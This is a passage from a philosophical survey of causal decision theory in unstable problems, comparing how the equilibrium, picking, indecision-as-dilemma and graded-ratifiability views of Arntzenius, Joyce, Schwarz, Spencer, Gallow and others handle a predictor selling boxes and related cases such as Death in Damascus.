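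For example, suppose she starts 80% confident that she will buy B1 and gives 10% each to B2 and declining. She rates B1 at 12.5 cents, B2 at about $1.44 and the status quo at about 24 cents. Only B2 is rated above the status quo, so she shifts credence to it from both other options. As she becomes less confident that she will buy B1, B1 becomes more attractive, while her credence in declining keeps shrinking towards zero.

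The odds and the 69 cents are the same as with the fair coin that ratificationists recommend, but this buyer needs no coin. She also copes with a complication that Oesterheld and Conitzer raise for buyers who randomize only when they are indifferent. They suggest that an extra cent in B1 might end the indifference, so that an ordinary causal theorist just buys B1. In Arntzenius's theory, the buyer's credences shift until she is indifferent again. B1 is now worth $1.635 − $1.875q1, and setting this equal to $1.625 − $1.875(1 − q1) gives q1 = 1.885/3.75, or about 0.503. She is slightly more confident that she will buy B1, and therefore slightly more confident that it is empty, which cancels the extra cent. The seller would have to add $1.875 to B1 before she became certain of buying it, and he would then lose money.

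### When there is more than one equilibrium

In some problems the equilibrium that an agent reaches depends on her initial probabilities. Harper sees this as a weakness of Skyrms's model. He describes a game in which players who begin with equal probabilities settle on an equilibrium that he thinks rational players would avoid, and concludes that the model needs some constraint on starting points. Arntzenius adds the rule that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium whose utility is at least as high as that of any other, so which equilibrium is best does not depend on where she starts.

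This rule causes trouble for the buyer when the seller leaves both boxes empty on predicting that she will decline. B1 is then full only if he predicted B2, so U(B1) = −$0.625 + $1.875q2, and U(B2) = −$0.625 + $1.875q1. There are three equilibria:

| Credences in B1, B2 and declining | Value of each box | Utility of the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −$0.625 | $0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $0 | $0 |
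| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $0.3125 | $0.3125 |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. A buyer who is equally inclined towards the two boxes and follows Skyrms's steps comes to expect to decline if her credence in declining starts above 1/3, and to buy if it starts below 1/3. Arntzenius's rule rejects both equilibria worth $0 and selects the one in which she is certain to buy.

If the seller foresees which box she will buy with his usual accuracy, this is the worst of the three for her, since anyone who buys from him loses 62.5 cents on average. Ratificationism lets a buyer without a coin decline here, and Skyrms's steps would lead some buyers to decline too. A buyer who follows the selection rule buys anyway, so the seller no longer needs to fill both boxes to keep her from declining.

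### Plommer's objection

At equilibrium, the buyer appears to gain 31 cents but in fact loses twice that. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, traces the error to the utility of the status quo, which Skyrms and Arntzenius calculate by averaging the utilities of the acts. Plommer uses a bet about pets to show why this can go wrong. Tom and Tim are brothers of the same species, equally likely to be cats or dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100. Each bet is fair on its own, but Tom's species, which determines your bet, also implies that the bet will lose.

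A predictor who foresees the agent's actual act has the same effect. In one of Plommer's cases, a game-show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the contestant will not open, and pays her an extra $10 if she opens box A. She is in equilibrium when her credence that she will open A is 11/20, and each box then seems worth $55. But the host always foresees which box she opens, so she never gets the $100, and her mixed decision is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50. Johnny's equilibrium likewise seems worth 0, but if he pushes, he is probably a psychopath, so his mixed decision is really worth 10/99 × (−89), or about −9.

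The averaging is correct for a predictor who foresees only the probabilities in a mixed decision and not the resulting act. Plommer accepts what Wallace (2010) says about such predictors in *Diachronic Rationality and Prediction-Based Games*, but thinks Wallace makes the same mistake as Arntzenius about the psychopath button.

Plommer also proves a general result for cases with two unratifiable acts, where the agent's credences about the world given each act stay fixed. A mixed decision is then worth the average of what each act is worth *given that she performs it*, and the agent always prefers some act to the mixture. The same calculation applies to the buyer's three acts. Each box is worth −$0.25 given that she buys it, so being undecided between them is also worth −$0.25. While she is undecided, firmly choosing either box is worth about 69 cents to her, and even declining, at $0, is better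 than staying undecided. Other mixtures fail too, because none is worth more than $0 and some box is always worth at least 69 cents. The buyer therefore has no ratifiable option, pure or mixed, against a seller who foresees her act.

Someone might defend the averaging by denying that the buyer's credences about the prediction given each act stay fixed. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses an idea from Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey that could support this denial. If a predictor can foresee an act only through the beliefs and desires that lead to it, then an agent who knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from the act itself. A buyer who knew she was evenly torn would then learn nothing about the seller's prediction from reaching for B1, and 69 cents would be the right value for her mixed decision.

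However, if the seller knew only that she was evenly torn between the boxes, he could only guess which one she would buy, and in the standard offer he does much better than guessing. Plommer's objection therefore holds in the standard offer, but not if she has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot foresee.

Arntzenius can still reply that he never treated a mixed decision as something an agent performs. Plommer grants that the theory may be right about credences, but prefers an argument from Joyce for the same conclusion. Joyce argues that an agent who knows she maximizes causal expected utility cannot consistently give credence to an act she can see is not the best. This argument doesn't use the utility of the status quo, and it still requires a credence of 1/2 in each box in the standard offer.

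A reader commenting on Schwarz's post about problems without equilibria gives another reason to deny that indecision is an option. Suppose the man in Damascus can go to Aleppo, stay, or be undecided, and Death foresees how any indecision will end. In equilibrium, the man has a credence of 1/2 in each city and 0 in being undecided. But someone split evenly between the cities is undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but he insists that a theory that offers it as the solution must take into account what happens to undecided people.

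Arntzenius's selection rule needs a value for each equilibrium, and here the objection can help the buyer. When the seller leaves the boxes empty for decliners, the equilibrium of certain purchase is worth −$0.625 by Plommer's method, the unstable equilibrium about −$0.42, and declining $0, so the rule selects declining. This correction cannot help her in the standard offer, because the only equilibrium there has her buying a box.

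She doesn't escape regret either. In equilibrium she values B1 at $0.69. That value falls to −$0.25 if she finds herself buying B1 and rises to $1.625 if she finds herself buying B2. These average $0.69, so her valuations of B1 satisfy the principle that Arntzenius used against evidentialists. But she can foresee that she will value whichever box she buys at −$0.25, which is what Piaf's maxim was meant to rule out. Plommer notices the same difficulty in the psychopath case. If the agent sees his hand moving towards the button, he becomes more confident that he will push it, and any confidence above the equilibrium level makes him want to stop.

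Schwarz objects that a decision theory should connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behavior, so that someone could use it as instructions for building an ideal agent. Arntzenius's theory provides no further instructions once the buyer is evenly torn between the boxes. By then she is certain that she will buy one of them, and a seller who can foresee which one she will buy makes an average of 25 cents from her.

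## Joyce: any option left at equilibrium may be chosen

Arntzenius's theory leaves the buyer evenly torn between the boxes and does not tell her what to do next. James Joyce addresses this in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), where he argues that an agent who has deliberated to equilibrium may choose any option that she then rates at least as highly as every other, even if she knows she will regret it. He developed the view in a 2018 chapter of Ahmed's essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*. According to Spencer's review of the collection, also titled *Newcomb's Problem*, the chapter's main claims are that rationality requires an agent to reach equilibrium before she decides and that CDT never gives bad advice to an agent who has reached it.

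### Full Information

Joyce distinguishes rating one's acts from acting on the ratings. CDT always rates acts by the agent's current credences, but those credences may omit something she could easily learn. His principle of Full Information therefore tells her not to act until her credences reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. In his blackjack example, a player who has not yet looked at all the cards she is allowed to see can still estimate whether to take another one. Her estimate may be right given what she knows, but she should look at the cards before acting on it.

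An agent also gets free evidence from her own deliberation, since finding that one act looks best gives her reason to think she will do it. Joyce therefore has her follow Skyrms's model until she reaches equilibrium, where her ratings of the acts give her no new evidence about what she will do.

Joyce applies this to Murder Lesion, which Andy Egan devised as a counterexample to CDT. Mary, a trained shot, is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred, and is fairly confident she won't. She knows of a brain lesion that makes people attempt murder and miss, and most people who shoot have it. Since she doubts she will shoot, she also doubts she has the lesion, so CDT initially recommends shooting. Egan finds this plainly irrational, because if she does shoot, she will probably miss.

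Suppose that a hit is worth 10 to Mary, a miss −30 and not shooting 0, and that she misses if and only if she has the lesion. If q is her credence that she has it, shooting is worth 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q. Suppose also that her credence in the lesion is 0.7 given that she shoots and 0.1 given that she refrains.

| Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
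| 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −6 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −18 |

If Mary starts in the second row, shooting looks better than refraining, so she becomes more inclined to shoot and more worried about the lesion. She reaches equilibrium when her credence in the lesion is 0.25, the figure in Joyce's version of the case. Shooting, refraining and any mixture of the two are then all worth 0. Joyce concludes that CDT permits Mary to do any of these things, whereas Egan supposed that it requires her to shoot.

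Mary still has to do something, and if she starts to favor one act, the other looks better. In the 2018 chapter, Joyce answers that she should "pick". Another review of the collection, Gallow's *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, quotes Joyce's explanation that picking selects among equally good acts without responding to differences in utility, and is "inherently arational". Mary's choice is irrevocable, so when she finds herself picking the gun and thinks worse of shooting, she does not deliberate again.

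### Why regret does not count again

Whatever Mary picks, she will wish she had picked the other act. She rates shooting at −18 once she has decided to shoot, and at 6 once she has decided to refrain. Neither act is ratifiable, but Joyce denies that this counts against either. He thinks that requiring ratifiability on top of CDT would count regret twice.

Mary would regret shooting because she would then think that she probably had the lesion and would miss. But the rating of 0 already accounts for the risk of a miss. Her credence in the lesion is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25, which includes the chance that she is about to shoot and what that would reveal. The expected loss from a miss, 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, then cancels the expected gain from a hit, 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If she lowered the rating of shooting again because she would regret it, she would be counting the same risk twice.

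A ratificationist can answer that the rating of shooting reflects only part of the risk. If Mary shoots, her credence in the lesion will be 0.7, and it is only 0.25 now because she may still refrain. Joyce would reply that Mary doesn't yet know that she will shoot. Someone who rates shooting by a credence of 0.7 and refraining by a credence of 0.1 is following EDT. The ratificationist doesn't do that, since she rates both acts by the same credences, but she does rule out an act that looks as good as any other on the basis of a decision Mary hasn't made.

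Joyce disagrees with Arntzenius over the same issue. Both think Mary should be at equilibrium when she decides, Arntzenius because a rational person should not foresee regret, and Joyce because Mary should use her evidence. Joyce can therefore accept that an agent at equilibrium still knows she will regret whatever she does, which is a problem for Arntzenius.

### Armendt's simpler defense

Armendt thinks CDT can answer Egan without requiring equilibrium. In what he calls the Simple Response, CDT recommends whichever act has the highest causal expected utility given the agent's current credences. It recommends shooting while Mary doubts she has the lesion, and refraining once her inclination to shoot has made her suspect she does. Egan takes the advice that fits her earlier credences and objects that it is bad advice for someone with her later ones.

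Armendt also suggests that people feel so sure Mary should refrain because they take only one step in her deliberation, from wanting to shoot to suspecting that she has the lesion. One more step would take them back toward shooting, because a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion and would hit if she shot. Joyce suggested that the feeling comes from how Egan frames the case and from people's tendency to give losses more weight than gains.

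On Armendt's view, deliberation may end because the agent is tired or has other things to do, and she should then act on the credences she has. Joyce would agree that she need not go on deliberating when doing so has a downside for her, since Full Information covers only free evidence. Armendt adds that the exact credences at equilibrium can be very hard to work out in a complicated case, but an agent who sees that she is heading for a tie can skip the calculation and "just pick".

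This advice is what the seller of boxes would want, though it seems harmless for the man in Damascus. A buyer who stops early buys whichever box looks better at that point, and one box always looks better than declining. Armendt says that if she reaches the tie, any tiebreaker is as good as a mixed act. But a buyer who always takes the box that comes first in the alphabet loses 25 cents on average to a seller who is right 75% of the time, while one who tosses a coin whose outcome he can't foresee makes money. CDT at equilibrium doesn't distinguish between these two policies, because it rates both boxes equally and takes no account of how she chooses between them.

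### The gap in the standard offer

At the equilibrium of the standard offer, the buyer has a credence of 1/2 that she will buy each box, and she rates each box at about 69 cents and declining at $0. On Joyce's theory, she may therefore buy either box but may not decline. Full Information does not change this verdict, because she already knows how often the seller is right and further reflection would not change her ratings.

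But she also knows she will lose 25 cents on average. The table shows her equilibrium credence in each combination of purchase and prediction.

| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted no purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She buys B1 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| She buys B2 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | 1 |

CDT rates B1 using only the bottom row. B1 is full unless the seller predicted B1, so it is full with probability 0.5625, and buying it is worth 0.5625 × $3 − $1 = $0.6875. Her actual average result depends on the cells above. The box she buys is empty in the two cells with 0.375, so it is full with probability 0.25, which gives the average loss of 25 cents. The difference of about 94 cents comes entirely from the correlation between her pick and the prediction.

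Joyce does not make the mistake Plommer found in Arntzenius, which was to average the boxes' ratings and treat the result as the value of being undecided. He can accept both the 69 cents and the −25 cents. B1 and B2 are each worth 69 cents because that is what the buyer should expect each to bring her before she knows which she will pick. The −25 cents is a forecast of how her picking will turn out, and "buy whichever box I end up picking" is not on her list of options. The dispute is about whether she should compare declining with B1 and B2 separately or with what will happen to her if she doesn't decline.

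The same gap appears in a case Spencer uses against Joyce. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor has already filled one of the boxes. If he expected her to take a box, he put $100 in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide which box to put the $100 in. At equilibrium, each box is worth $50 to her, so she may take either box but not the envelope. People who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box almost always get nothing. People who take an empty box cannot use Lewis's excuse that the money was never available, because there was $100 in the other box and $40 in the envelope.

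Gallow, who describes himself as a lapsed causal decision theorist, finds Joyce's defense compelling but sees a problem with picking. He imagines someone who must drink from one of two vials. A predictor has poisoned the vial he expects her to choose, and he is right 60% of the time. Suppose she must first decide whether to leave the choice to a later pick. If she follows CDT, she treats the pick as a future event, takes into account that it leads to poison 60% of the time, and will pay a little to avoid it. But if the vials and the means of avoiding the pick are all available at once, she ignores the correlation and won't pay.

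In the standard offer, suppose a buyer is outside the shop and knows that she would pick a box if she went in. She should stay outside, because the visit is worth −25 cents to her. If she is already inside and declining is one of her three options, she should not decline. Joyce explains the difference by saying that picking is not an option in either case, and that B1 and B2 are options only in the second. Gallow replies that in both cases the pick is still in the future when she stops deliberating, and he can't see why she should let it go ahead in one case and prevent it in the other.

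### A ticket that pays on survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection adds a bet to Death in Damascus. When the man chooses his city, he must also choose whether to buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. Suppose he cares how much money he leaves his children, so the dollar matters to him even if he dies.

He now has four options: he can go to either city, with or without a ticket. At equilibrium, he has a credence of 1/2 that Death's book lists Damascus, so he thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city. He therefore expects to gain 1/2 × $11 − $1 = $4.50 by buying the ticket. He drops the two options without a ticket, and under Joyce's theory he may pick either of the others. But if Death's predictions never fail, the ticket never pays. Once he has picked a city, he agrees that the ticket is worthless and would sell it back for a cent, which leaves the seller 99 cents ahead.

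In the original story, CDT makes the man no worse off, because he dies whatever he does. With the ticket, he loses a dollar that he could have kept. He would also have kept it if he had made the two choices at different times. He would refuse a ticket sold only before he chose a city, because he would foresee that Death would find him, and one sold only afterwards, because he would know where Death was. He buys the ticket only because under CDT he evaluates the bet and the journey together, using credences on which Death's location is independent of his own.

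*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, traces the problem to this assumption of independence. In its version of the story, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. At Joyce's equilibrium, the man is 50.05% confident that he will stay. He values either city at about half a million dollars, although he is certain that Death will be wherever he goes and on average he actually loses about $500. Yudkowsky and Soares object to how he chooses rather than to what he believes. He knows Death can predict him, but he chooses by imagining that Death has failed to predict this one choice. They propose that an agent should instead imagine her decision procedure giving a different answer, so that an accurate prediction of it changes too.

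### How a Joycean might reply

Joyce insists that an extreme correlation between an agent's acts and the state of the world undermines her freedom to choose. He can therefore answer the ticket case as follows. If the man is certain that, however he decides, the book names the city where he will be, he will find it hard to regard both cities as open to him. If they aren't both open, he has no choice to make, and CDT has not given him bad advice.

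But the objection still works if Death sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Death is right 75% of the time and the ticket pays $3 instead of $11. At equilibrium, the man still thinks he has an even chance of surviving, so he values the ticket at 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Its actual expected value is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, the same as that of a box in the standard offer. Even if Death is right only 55% of the time, a ticket that pays between $2 and about $2.22 will still make the seller money on average. Nobody would say that a man has lost his freedom because someone can predict his choice 55% of the time.

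Joyce's claim that the regret an agent fears may be unwarranted helps the buyer more. The buyer expects to regret buying B1 because she expects the purchase to be evidence that the seller foresaw it. A Joycean can doubt that it would be evidence by appealing to Eells and Jeffrey's idea that a predictor foresees an act only through the beliefs and desires that lead to it. An evenly torn buyer's pick would then be no evidence about the prediction, so she would have nothing to regret and would do as well on average as her ratings suggest.

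This reply depends on how the seller makes his predictions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by describing versions of Newcomb's problem that could really happen, with predictors who rely on statistical patterns in people's behavior. One of his conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing a participant knows, including how her deliberation is going, should change her credence that the prediction is right given what she does. In the standard offer, the buyer at equilibrium knows that she is evenly torn. For the condition to hold there, the seller must predict people in that state as accurately as he predicts everyone else. A seller who knew only which sorts of people lean towards B1 would predict evenly torn buyers less accurately.

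However, the seller only needs to predict torn buyers slightly better than chance. The record of the rock-paper-scissors bot suggests that buyers who "just pick" would have patterns he could use. A Joycean could insist that a buyer with such patterns is not really following CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this defense and point out that it implies nobody can follow CDT without being unpredictable to the seller. Joyce's principles do not require this unpredictability. They require the buyer to collect free evidence about what her acts would cause, and she can do that even if her habits of picking are obvious to someone else.

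Neal defends CDT in a different way. A nearly perfect predictor, Neal argues, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and she could not then tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. If she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the million to be in the box, so CDT recommends taking one box. The same reasoning might lead the buyer to decline.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version of the standard offer that can test this hope. The predictor simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulated buyer leaves. If the simulated buyer takes neither box, he puts $3 in one at random. When the real and simulated buyers cannot randomize independently of each other, the best policy to adopt in advance is to take neither box.

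But suppose the buyer intends to decline and thinks she may be either the real buyer or the simulated one. If she is real, her simulated copy has declined, so each box has an even chance of holding $3 and buying one gains her 50 cents on average. If she is simulated, buying a box only changes which box the predictor fills, and the real buyer declines anyway. So she prefers buying to declining unless she is certain that she is the simulation. In the standard offer, the seller fills both boxes if he expects the buyer to decline, so a real buyer who changed her mind would gain $2, which makes buying even more tempting.

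## The view that no option is rational when the tie-break is foreseen

Joyce lets a buyer who is evenly torn between the boxes pick either one, even if the seller has probably foreseen her pick. Schwarz thinks she cannot rationally end her deliberation evenly torn against such a seller. On his view, she should compare the value of each box with the value of being undecided, which is low when the seller can foresee what she will do next.

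### What a state of indecision is worth

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, treats indecision as a real psychological state that has effects. Some process outside the agent's reasoning eventually selects an act, and the more she inclines toward an act, the more likely the process is to select it. Arif Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* Schwarz is discussing, objects that an agent who is confident of doing one thing while indifferent between it and the alternative seems to have given up her agency. Schwarz accepts that she has a kind of "reduced agency", in that she fully controls whether she is decided or undecided but has only probabilistic control over how her body then moves.

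If indecision has effects, its value is what the agent should expect to result from it. According to *Dicing with death*, Schwarz's reply to a paper of the same name by Ahmed, Skyrms's method of averaging the acts' utilities usually gives this value but fails if, for example, indecision causes the agent severe pain. It also fails, as Plommer argued, if someone can foresee how her indecision will end.

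In the standard offer, where the seller is right 75% of the time, being evenly torn is therefore worth −$0.25 to the buyer while each box looks worth about 69 cents. He needs far less foresight than that to make her indecision unstable. Suppose he predicts B1 and B2 with probability 0.4375 each when she is evenly torn, and no purchase with probability 0.125. Let r be the probability that he predicted the box she ends up buying. That box is full with probability 1 − r, so being torn is worth

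$3 × (1 − r) − $1 = $2 − $3r.

She still values firmly choosing a particular box at $0.6875, because r does not affect her current credence that the box is full.

| Probability that he predicted the box she ends up buying | Value of being torn | Value of each box | Is being torn stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4375 (luck alone) | $0.6875 | $0.6875 | Yes |
| 0.55 | $0.35 | $0.6875 | No |
| 0.75 | −$0.25 | $0.6875 | No |

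If the seller matches her only by luck, the indecision that Schwarz recommends earns her more than an evidentialist gets by declining. If the seller predicts any better than that, her indecision is unstable, but she doesn't lose money on average unless r exceeds 2/3. A buyer can therefore lack a stable state even when indecision would earn her money.

### How this fits with the existence proof

Arntzenius proved that if deliberation is continuous, some set of credences is always in equilibrium. Schwarz explains the apparent conflict by pointing out that such results assume indecision is worth the average of the acts' utilities.

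The fixed-point theorem guarantees only that a round of deliberation leaves some set of credences unchanged. Showing that no act looks better than the status quo at those credences takes a further step. If the status quo is worth the average of the acts, at least one act to which the agent gives some credence is no better than average. Nash's rule lowers her credence in that act if any other act beats the status quo. Her credences can therefore stay unchanged only if no act beats the status quo.

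This step fails when indecision is worth less than the average, because every act may then beat it. Suppose the buyer follows Nash's rule but values the status quo at −$0.25 times her credence that she will buy. Her credences can then settle at about 0.45 for each box and 0.10 for declining. Each box is worth about 78 cents, declining is worth $0, and staying undecided is worth about −22 cents. All three acts look better than her present state, but the increases the rule assigns are proportional to her current credences, so the credences don't move. Her state is a fixed point but not an equilibrium in Schwarz's sense, which requires that no option beat it. Arntzenius can avoid this result because he regards a mixed decision as a set of credences and doesn't give it a value of its own.

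### Forbidding every option

Schwarz isn't sure what to say about problems without equilibria. One response is to keep the demand for stability and conclude that the buyer faces a rational dilemma, in which every option is irrational. Buying B1 would then violate CDT, so the theory would not recommend her loss. But declining would violate it too, so the theory would give her no reason to keep her dollar.

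*Dicing with death* makes a case for accepting dilemmas. Suppose Death can foresee how a man's indecision will end but not how a coin will land, and the man can toss a coin only at the cost of his arms. If he is confident that he will toss, he thinks that going straight to Aleppo would give him a fair chance of surviving with his arms. Going straight to either city looks hopeless, so neither is a rational choice, but this supports tossing only if some option has to be rational. Likewise, showing that it is irrational to buy from the seller does not show that it is rational to decline, and a buyer who has decided to decline thinks each box is worth $1.625.

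In an earlier post, Schwarz was less willing to treat all the options alike. He described an agent deciding whether to push a button, whose duplicate will make the same choice as she does. If she is fairly certain that the duplicate will push, then according to CDT, she should not push, so that she gains €100. But once she decides not to push, she can be certain that the duplicate won't push either and that she will lose €1,000. Some accounts imply that whatever she does is equally rational or irrational, but Schwarz wrote that this "seems wrong".

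Weirich argues that an option can be rational without being ratifiable. Under his rule, an improvement doesn't count if it leads back to where the agent began, as every improvement does in the standard offer.

Philosophers also disagree about whether every decision problem has a determinate answer. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, thinks that every problem does, and cites Briggs (2010) for the most sustained argument against this view. Briggs argues that an adequate decision theory must satisfy both a Pareto principle and a principle of self-sovereignty, and proves that no theory can satisfy both. Spencer avoids Briggs's conclusion by rejecting both principles.

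In Spencer's counterexample to the Pareto principle, an agent points to one of two boxes with either hand and receives what is in it. One box holds $100 and the other nothing, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. A predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't choose. He is right 90% of the time about right-handed choices but only 50% of the time about left-handed ones, so people who use their right hand receive $15 on average and people who use their left receive $50. Spencer thinks the agent should use her left hand, even though pointing to the same box with her right would pay $5 more wherever the money is. Someone who thinks the buyer should decline doesn't have to reject the Pareto principle, because neither of the seller's boxes pays more than declining under every prediction.

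### Silence and blame for the loss

Another response is to apply the demand for stability only to problems that have an equilibrium. The theory would then give no verdict on the standard offer, neither permitting nor forbidding any option. A similar view is that it is indeterminate whether the buyer may take a box. Schwarz points out that every existing decision theory gives no verdict on some problems, notably those in which expected utilities are undefined.

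Schwarz concedes that it would be somewhat problematic if CDT licensed choices that together led to a sure loss, but he denies that it does so in the seller's case. His defense depends on what it means for a theory to permit an act. If a theory permits whatever it doesn't forbid, then a theory that gives no verdict on the buyer's choice permits her to take B1. But if a theory permits only the acts it classifies as rational, such a theory doesn't permit her to buy, and a critic can't say that CDT licenses her loss.

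The defense doesn't change the seller's income. A buyer who gets no advice and takes each of the three options equally often buys a box two times in three and loses about 17 cents per meeting on average. If CDT gives no advice, it doesn't tell people to lose money, but it doesn't protect them from losing it either. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that even if such offers lay outside CDT's scope, we would still want a theory that gives good recommendations to predictable agents, such as computer programs.

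### The demand for guidance

The main objection to both responses is that the buyer still has to do something, since even leaving the shop because no option is rational amounts to declining. Spencer holds that permissions must by their nature be able to guide an agent. On his account, an agent can choose an option because it is best by some measure only if she can know that it is best, and could still know this given that she chooses it. Causal expected utility cannot guide the buyer in this way, because any option she chooses for being best is no longer best once she has chosen it.

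Someone who holds that no option is rational can reply that bad advice doesn't help. The plain CDT that Armendt defends always gives advice, but in the standard offer that advice is always to buy a box.

A better reply is that some unstable states are still better than others. *Dicing with death* suggests ranking them by the payoff the agent should expect in each. In the standard offer, any state is worth −$0.25 times the probability that she will buy, so declining ranks highest. If r, the rate at which the seller correctly predicts a torn buyer's pick, is only 55%, being evenly torn ranks highest, with an expected gain of 35 cents. A buyer who follows this ranking stays undecided if r is below 2/3 and declines if it is higher, and she never loses money on average. Someone who believes in dilemmas can also use the ranking, and say that declining is irrational but less bad than buying.

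The ranking uses the evidentialist's conditional expectations, so a causal theorist needs to explain why they matter only when there is no equilibrium. This restriction is also harder to defend when an equilibrium is very bad. Schwarz imagines a traveler who can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If the god Dionysos foresees that the traveler will go to Aleppo or Damascus, he meets him there and does something mildly unpleasant to him, worth −1. If Dionysos foresees Homs, he releases a gas that makes the other two cities worth −25. Homs is worth −20 because another god will torture the traveler there. Homs is ratifiable, and Schwarz thinks it is probably the only equilibrium, but going there seems crazy.

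He considers avoiding this verdict by evaluating groups of options. A group's value is the average of its members' causal expected utilities. A group is ratifiable if, given that the agent will choose from it, no alternative looks better. The agent discards every option outside the best ratifiable group. If no state of indecision within that group is stable, she may choose any member.

This rule lets the traveler avoid Homs, but it would not protect the buyer. If the options in a group are equally likely, the group of both boxes is worth about 69 cents and the group of all three options about 67 cents. The rule therefore rules out declining and lets her buy either box. With other probabilities, the group of all three can be worth more, and she may then decline. But every ratifiable group in the standard offer contains both boxes, so the rule never forbids buying one.

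Spencer offers a more systematic explanation of why conditional expectations sometimes matter. The states used to calculate causal expected utility describe the laws of nature and the world's whole history up to the decision. If no option is best on these states both before and after the agent chooses it, Spencer removes the most recent part of the history and recalculates. In the standard offer, he eventually removes everything from the prediction onward, so the states describe how reliable the seller is but not which boxes he filled. Buying either box then has an expected value of −$0.25 and declining has an expected value of $0, whatever the buyer believes about her choice, so she must decline. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is already best on the full history, so the agent takes both.

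Spencer calls the theory speculative. It assumes that shortening the history makes the resulting measure a worse guide, so the agent should shorten it no more than she has to. To support this assumption, Spencer simulated 15,000 random decision problems. With the average score of causal expected utility set to 1, the scores fell steadily as the states became coarser, reaching 0.9642 for conditional expectation. But each measure's score was the causal expected utility of the options it selected, so causal expected utility was bound to score highest. By the same scoring, a rule that has the buyer choose the better-looking box scores higher than one that has her decline.

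## Ranking unstable options by how unstable they are

On Spencer's theory, the buyer should decline, because an agent with no stable option should fall back on conditional expectations. Other philosophers stay closer to causal decision theory. They think instability comes in degrees, and that an agent with no ratifiable option should prefer the one she would have less reason to reverse. Someone who presses Egan's psychopath button will desperately wish he hadn't, because he is probably about to die, while someone who doesn't press it will only mildly wish he had. On this view he should not press it, although neither option is ratifiable.

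### Comparing two options

*Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (Wedgwood 2013) starts from Gandalf's remark to Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings* that people cannot choose the times they live in, only what to do in them. Wedgwood infers that an agent should compare her options only within each state of the world, without caring whether that state is generous or harsh. But he weights the states as an evidentialist does, by her credence in them given that she chooses the option. He supports this by an analogy with belief. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may well be true, but nobody can believe it and be right, so a thinker should ask how probable a proposition would be if she believed it. Likewise, an agent should ask how good an option would be if she chose it.

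With two options, Wedgwood sets a benchmark in each state halfway between their payoffs. The score of option A is the sum, over all states K, of

P(K given A) × (payoff of A in K − benchmark in K).

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark whether or not the million is there, and taking one is $500 below it. The agent therefore takes both, however good the predictor is. In Wedgwood's version of the psychopath case, pressing the button is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and all psychopaths press but no one else does. Relative to the benchmark, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so the agent should not press.

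David Barnett reaches the same verdicts in an unpublished manuscript, *Graded Ratifiability*, and so does Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*. Write V_A(B) for the causal expected utility of B on the credences the agent would have after deciding on A. Gallow's measure is then

N(A, B) = [V_A(A) − V_A(B)] − [V_B(B) − V_B(A)].

The first bracket is how much better the agent would think A was than B if she chose A. The second is how much better she would think B was than A if she chose B. She has reason to prefer A if N(A, B) is positive. With only two options, the difference between Wedgwood's scores is half of N, so the theories always agree.

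Gallow applies the measure to a case in which Death correctly predicts 90% of the people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. If the traveler has decided on Aleppo, he values Aleppo at 4 and Damascus at 6. If he has decided on Damascus, he values Damascus at 1 and Aleppo at 9. So N(Aleppo, Damascus) = −2 − (−8) = 6, and he should go to Aleppo. Joyce would let him pick either city at equilibrium. Under Gallow's rule, the traveler's initial opinion about where he will go makes no difference, because the formula uses only credences conditional on each choice. Gallow sees this as an advantage because the traveler can foresee what deciding on a city will tell him and should take that into account beforehand.

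The rule can also disagree with EDT when both options are ratifiable. Suppose a predictor put $10,000 in box A if he expected the agent to choose A. If he expected her to choose B, he put $1,000 in B and paid $1,000,000 into her bank account. An evidentialist chooses B because people who choose B are rich. Under the rule, the agent chooses A, because A beats B by $10,000 if she chooses A, while B beats A by only $1,000 if she chooses B. Either choice in cases like this seems rational to Robert Bassett. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, replies that the rule could permit both options whenever both are ratifiable.

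### Three options and the problem of cycles

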